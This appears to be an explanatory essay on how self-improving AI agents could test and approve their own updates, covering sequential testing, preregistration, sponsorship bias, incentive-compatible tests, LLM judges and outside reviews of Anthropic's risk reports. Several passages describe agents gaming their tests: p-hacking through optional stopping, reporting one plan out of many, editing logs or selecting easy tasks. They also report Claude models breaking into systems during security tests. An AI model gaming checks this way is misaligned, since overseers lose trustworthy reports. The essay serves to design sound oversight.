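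In one simulation, the data changed each time a rule based on repeated significance tests approved a new model, and the new model then did worse than passing cases on would have. The testing rule performed poorly, while learning-to-approve passed more cases on over time. An agent's updates can cause such changes in practice. For example, users who learn to trust a system may start to bring it harder problems.

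Simple repeated tests did well on real data. Feng used ten years of intensive-care records to predict which patients would die in hospital. The average loss was about 0.08 with either repeated tests or learning-to-approve. Adopting every retrained model immediately gave a slightly lower loss, 0.075. On Yelp reviews, where the task was to predict a reviewer's star rating from the text, repeated tests did best and learning-to-approve came close. So learning-to-approve is mainly useful for protecting against changes more harmful than those in either dataset.

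Keeping the incumbent was not safe in either case. The loss of the original hospital model rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. The average error of a Yelp model trained on reviews from January 2008 rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Acceptance gates usually keep the incumbent when the evidence is inconclusive, so an agent also needs to keep checking the version it already uses.

Drift also affects a fixed core of test tasks, which gradually stops resembling the agent's work. The operator can instead fix the method for choosing and grading tasks. For example, each month staff could use the same instructions to grade the agent's answers to a random sample of the previous month's requests. The test would then include new kinds of request without giving the agent direct control over it, though the agent could still influence the sample. If its curt replies drive away customers with difficult problems,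 next month's requests will be easier and its score will rise.

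## What does checking by someone else add?

Organisations often guard against self-interested decisions by separating duties, or dividing a decision among several parties so that none can complete it alone. A self-improving agent could hand over four jobs: designing the test, running it, interpreting the results and authorising adoption. Five common arrangements take different jobs away from the agent, so they protect against different failures.

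| Arrangement | What leaves the agent | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed before the data | Freedom to change the design or analysis later | Choosing an analysis for its result | A bad plan, or many plans with one reported |
| Platform that enforces stopping and counts attempts | Running the test | Early stopping, forgotten failures | A poor metric, interference |
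| Hidden confirmation set | Access to the final test data | Overfitting to familiar tasks | Faulty scoring, tasks unlike later use |
| Independent replication | Running and interpreting a second test | Luck, coding errors, invented results | Any fault that both tests share |
| Human approval | Authorising adoption | Harms that no metric records | Whatever the reviewer does not see |

Suppose the customer-support agent files a plan before each test, committing to include all customers, run for seven days and use one formula. It can no longer report only the returning customers because they gave the best result. But it could still file 40 plans and mention only the one that succeeded, unless the platform counts the plans.

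Replication removes interference only if the outside team also changes the design, for example by giving each version its own staff for hard requests. Human approval adds less when the reviewers work largely from results the agents collected, as at YouTube.

### Do plans fixed in advance change results?

Medical researchers have used public plans for decades. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Research teams had registered their main outcome in a public database beforehand for none of the 30 trials published before 2000 and for all 25 later trials. The share of trials with a significant benefit on the main outcome fell from 57% (17 of 30) to 8% (two of 25).

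Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to call one of those measures the main outcome, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000.

Registration and date coincide completely in this evidence, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop. Tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely cause, because about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

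The trials also changed in what they measured. By a rough count from the published list, 16 of the earlier trials measured things such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the later ones. This change cannot explain the whole drop, because among trials that counted deaths, strokes or other events, the number showing a benefit still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, a study of new cancer drugs, found instead that registered trials favoured the new drug at least as often as unregistered ones, even after allowing for trial size, blinding and industry funding. One possible reason is that researchers were quicker to register the trials they expected to succeed.

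Together, the two studies suggest that registration is useful but unreliable. A public plan has little effect if nobody compares it with the final report. An experiment platform can do better than a public registry because it can run the registered analysis itself and label any other analysis as exploratory.

### What changes when the tester has a stake?

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combines 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to have favourable results on effectiveness (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable effectiveness results, about 64% of the company-funded ones would.

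The usual signs of a badly run trial do not explain the gap. Company-funded studies did about as well as other studies on random assignment, follow-up and selective reporting. They did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). Their conclusions matched their results less often, but only six papers measured this.

Cochrane attributes the gap to biases that standard checks miss. Sponsors can choose a weak comparison treatment or a favourable outcome measure and then run the trial impeccably, so a clean procedural record does not rule out bias. The gap may also have an innocent explanation if companies pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising. An agent might likewise succeed more often because it screens its ideas well, so a high success rate does not prove bias.

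Having outsiders do only the analysis may not help much. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that company-funded trials favoured the sponsor's product in 93% of cases where only company staff analysed the data and in 87% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger between trials funded entirely by companies (92%) and those with other funders as well (80%). Heavily cited trials are not a typical sample, since successes attract more citations, and these comparisons do not separate bias from better candidate treatments.

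### How can a test discourage weak candidates?

A proposer that gains from approval may submit candidates it knows are weak. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, analyse this problem using the example of a drug company that decides whether to pay for a trial and a regulator that decides what counts as success.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect

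0.05 × $100 million − $10 million = −$5 million,

so it stays away. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect a profit of $40 million, so it runs the trial and hopes for luck. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, the regulator approves on average one useless drug for every 0.8 effective ones, and 56% of approved drugs are useless. The test has the same 5% error rate in both cases, but the higher prize attracts worse candidates.

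To keep useless candidates away, the regulator needs

chance of false approval × value of approval ≤ cost of the test.

Cutting the chance of false approval to 0.5% restores the expected loss of $5 million. Bates and colleagues also apply the calculation to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules, with trial costs of $50 million and a drug worth $10 billion. A company with a placebo would lose $44 million on average if it needed two successful trials, but gain $444 million if one success out of two were enough.

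A failed test by an AI agent costs very little. YouTube spent $20,000 on language-model fees over six months, at roughly 100 experiments a week, which is about $8 per experiment, not counting computing or live traffic. Failing also has no consequences for the agent unless its developers count failures against it.

Suppose the agent gets 20 points for each adopted change and loses one point per test. If a useless idea has a 2.5% chance of adoption, the agent loses half a point on average by testing it. If the agent can check the results ten times and stop when it likes, that chance rises to about 10%, and it gains about one point on average instead. So the deduction discourages testing useless ideas only if something also controls the error rate.

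Even with honest stopping, the charge screens out bad ideas only weakly. If good ideas pass 80% of the time, the agent gains by submitting any idea with more than about a 3% chance of working. A higher charge would screen out more bad ideas but also discourage some good ones. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies the similar problem of setting a significance threshold that balances false approvals against missed improvements when proposers respond to the threshold.

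Another option is to base the proposer's reward on the strength of the evidence instead of a yes-or-no result. Bates and colleagues prove that useless candidates are unprofitable on average exactly when the reward divided by the cost of entry is an e-value. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for a useless candidate, like the betting wealth described earlier. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this result to proposers who may stop their experiments whenever they like.

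In one of their schemes, the proposer earns a reward the first time the evidence reaches each milestone. Suppose the entry fee is 10 points, and the proposer gets 100 points when its betting wealth reaches 20 and another 500 when it reaches 100. A useless candidate has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 and a 1% chance of reaching 100. Whatever the stopping rule, the proposer's expected reward for such a candidate is therefore at most 0.05 × 100 + 0.01 × 500 = 10 points, no more than the entry fee.

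These results assume genuine data. In the model of Bates and colleagues, the company cannot secretly influence the trial's outcome. The payments therefore do not protect against an agent that edits its logs or selects easy tasks, so someone else still has to run the test. They can discourage an agent from making bad proposals, but only if its developers use the points to train or select it.

### Updates approved in advance

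The FDA traditionally approved only "locked" medical software, so each later change needed its own review. This works poorly for programs that could improve by learning from new patients. In 2019 the agency proposed a forerunner of its predetermined change control plans. As Feng and colleagues describe it, a company submits a list of the kinds of change it expects to make and a protocol for showing that each change is acceptable. Once the FDA approves both, the company may release updates that follow them without seeking approval again.

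In 2018, the FDA approved a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. In its evaluation, it detected 87% of blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the other scans. A plan could let its maker retrain it on more scans if new tests showed that one of these rates had risen and the other had fallen by no more than a set amount. Adding data from patients' health records would need more care, because the contents of those records change over time.

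An operator could give a self-improving agent a similar licence. The agent might be free to adopt changes to its prompt that pass a fixed test, while changes to its tools or permissions still need a person's approval. People would then judge the rule once instead of judging every prompt change, which makes the workload manageable.

A good rule is hard to write. Feng and colleagues point out that a company benefits from listing as many kinds of change as the regulator will allow, and that the 2019 proposal did not specify how a protocol should work. A rule that compares each version only with the last one permits bio-creep. Companies have also changed products for reasons unrelated to quality, such as to advertise them as new or to make it harder for competitors to compare against a fixed version.

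The rule also depends on the correct answers becoming available later. When a blood test predicts cancer, doctors and patients may act on the prediction and so change the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. Feng excludes software that predicts how much a treatment will help, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

### Is a second model an independent judge?

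If people cannot review every update, a developer might ask another language model to review them. How much this adds depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model wrongly approves 20% of bad updates. If their mistakes are independent, both approve 4% of the bad updates. If the second model instead approves 60% of the bad updates that the first one approved, both approve 12%.

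*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides some evidence on whether errors carry over. It starts from a weakness in ordinary preregistration. A plan is convincing if the data does not exist yet, but anyone can privately try prompts on a released language model until one gives the desired answer, and then register that prompt.

Their remedy is to commit in advance to using a model that has not been released yet as the judge. The researcher develops the analysis on current models, then registers the exact prompts, settings, exclusion rules and statistical test, along with which future models are eligible. Only the result from the first eligible model released afterwards counts. In their sample of releases, the average wait was about two weeks.

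Thomas and colleagues tested the idea with 20 models from four companies and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, the models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI. The researchers presumed that people had written all the reviews, and called a combination "hacked" if the model labelled at least 3% of them as AI-written. This happened in 23 cases, and in 17 of them (74%) the same combination did not produce the false result on the next model.

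The other six cases suggest that the models share some errors, though 23 cases are too few to be sure. A hacked combination produced the false result again on the next model 26% of the time, compared with about 12% for all valid combinations.

In the other task, the models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The later day should be chosen half the time, and Thomas and colleagues counted a rate of 53% or more as a hack. The next model blocked 32 of 44 hacks (73%), but chance could explain much of this. With 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of lucky results would fall below that threshold on a second try. In the preregistered part of the study, the next model blocked six of seven hacks.

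AgentX's instruction loop, where a language model scores the agents' work, could use the same method. The developers would finalize the tasks and scoring instructions, then have a newly released model score the old and new versions. The proposer could not have tuned its output to that judge, but it could still benefit from weaknesses many models share, such as a preference for long, confident proposals.

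A reviewer model from another company can still share the proposer's evidence and incentives. If it reads only the proposer's report, it can't see what the report leaves out. The AI reviewer that Luo and colleagues tested needed the logs and code to do better than chance. Incentives can overlap if the developer instructs both models to find improvements worth launching.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, and includes a review of that assessment by Claude, the company's own model. Such a review could find gaps in the argument, but it is much weaker evidence against a flaw that Claude models might share.

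A developer can measure how much a second model adds by planting updates with known faults and counting how many both models approve. In many cases, though, a fixed program that scores the old and new versions on hidden tasks is a better check, because it makes no judgement that the proposer could sway.

### How independent are outside reviews of AI companies?

Outside reviewers have begun to check some of the largest developers' claims about their own models. These reviews concern catastrophic risk, not whether an update improves performance, but they show how the division of duties works in practice.

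*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk from its models was low as of July. The reviewers work with METR, which evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They thought the report fell far short of what is needed to rule out misalignment with confidence. This disagreement about the reasons matters because a conclusion that rests on limited capabilities becomes less reliable with each stronger model.

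The review was not fully independent. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's check.

METR had more access for two documents it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's review of the February report, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, had concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

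The reviewer's greater access came with more secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been removed. Readers therefore get an outside judgement but cannot check much of the evidence behind it, and METR and Anthropic researchers themselves found that evidence hard to interpret.

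Preparing for an outside review can reveal mistakes before the review begins. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside reviewer. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

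Anthropic volunteered for these reviews. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading companies. Governments could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to examine a model before it influences its successor, but it would do little about the many smaller updates between major models, which would still need automatic checks.

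### The case for self-certification

Outside checking has drawbacks, and it is fairer to compare an AI agent with human experimenters than with a perfect judge. Product teams often design, run and interpret tests of their own ideas. The e-commerce firms that Miller and Hosanagar studied did this with essentially no p-hacking, so judging one's own work does not always lead to bias, particularly when the judge has something to lose by being wrong.

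Software also has advantages over people. It can apply the same stopping rule a thousand times without deviating from it, and record every attempt with almost no extra work. Developers can also replay an agent's choice of analysis, which they cannot do with a human analyst. These advantages hold only if the agent cannot turn off the recording or edit the plan.

Outsiders would struggle to review every experiment. Reviewing 100 experiments a week at half an hour each would take 50 hours, more than a full-time job. Tired or hurried reviewers may simply approve what they see. Users would also go without real improvements while they waited for reviews to finish.

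But a reviewer does not need to read every experiment. AgentX produced ten candidates for rollout from 100 live tests in three weeks, and a person could examine those ten closely if the platform supplied the full count of attempts. The reviewer could also audit a random sample of the rest. If an agent departed from its plan in 5% of experiments, an audit of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. At half an hour each, the audit would take 30 hours, compared with 650 hours for all the experiments YouTube's agents run in three months. The auditor would have to choose the sample after the experiments had finished and take the records from the platform, so that the agent could not prepare the records that would be checked.
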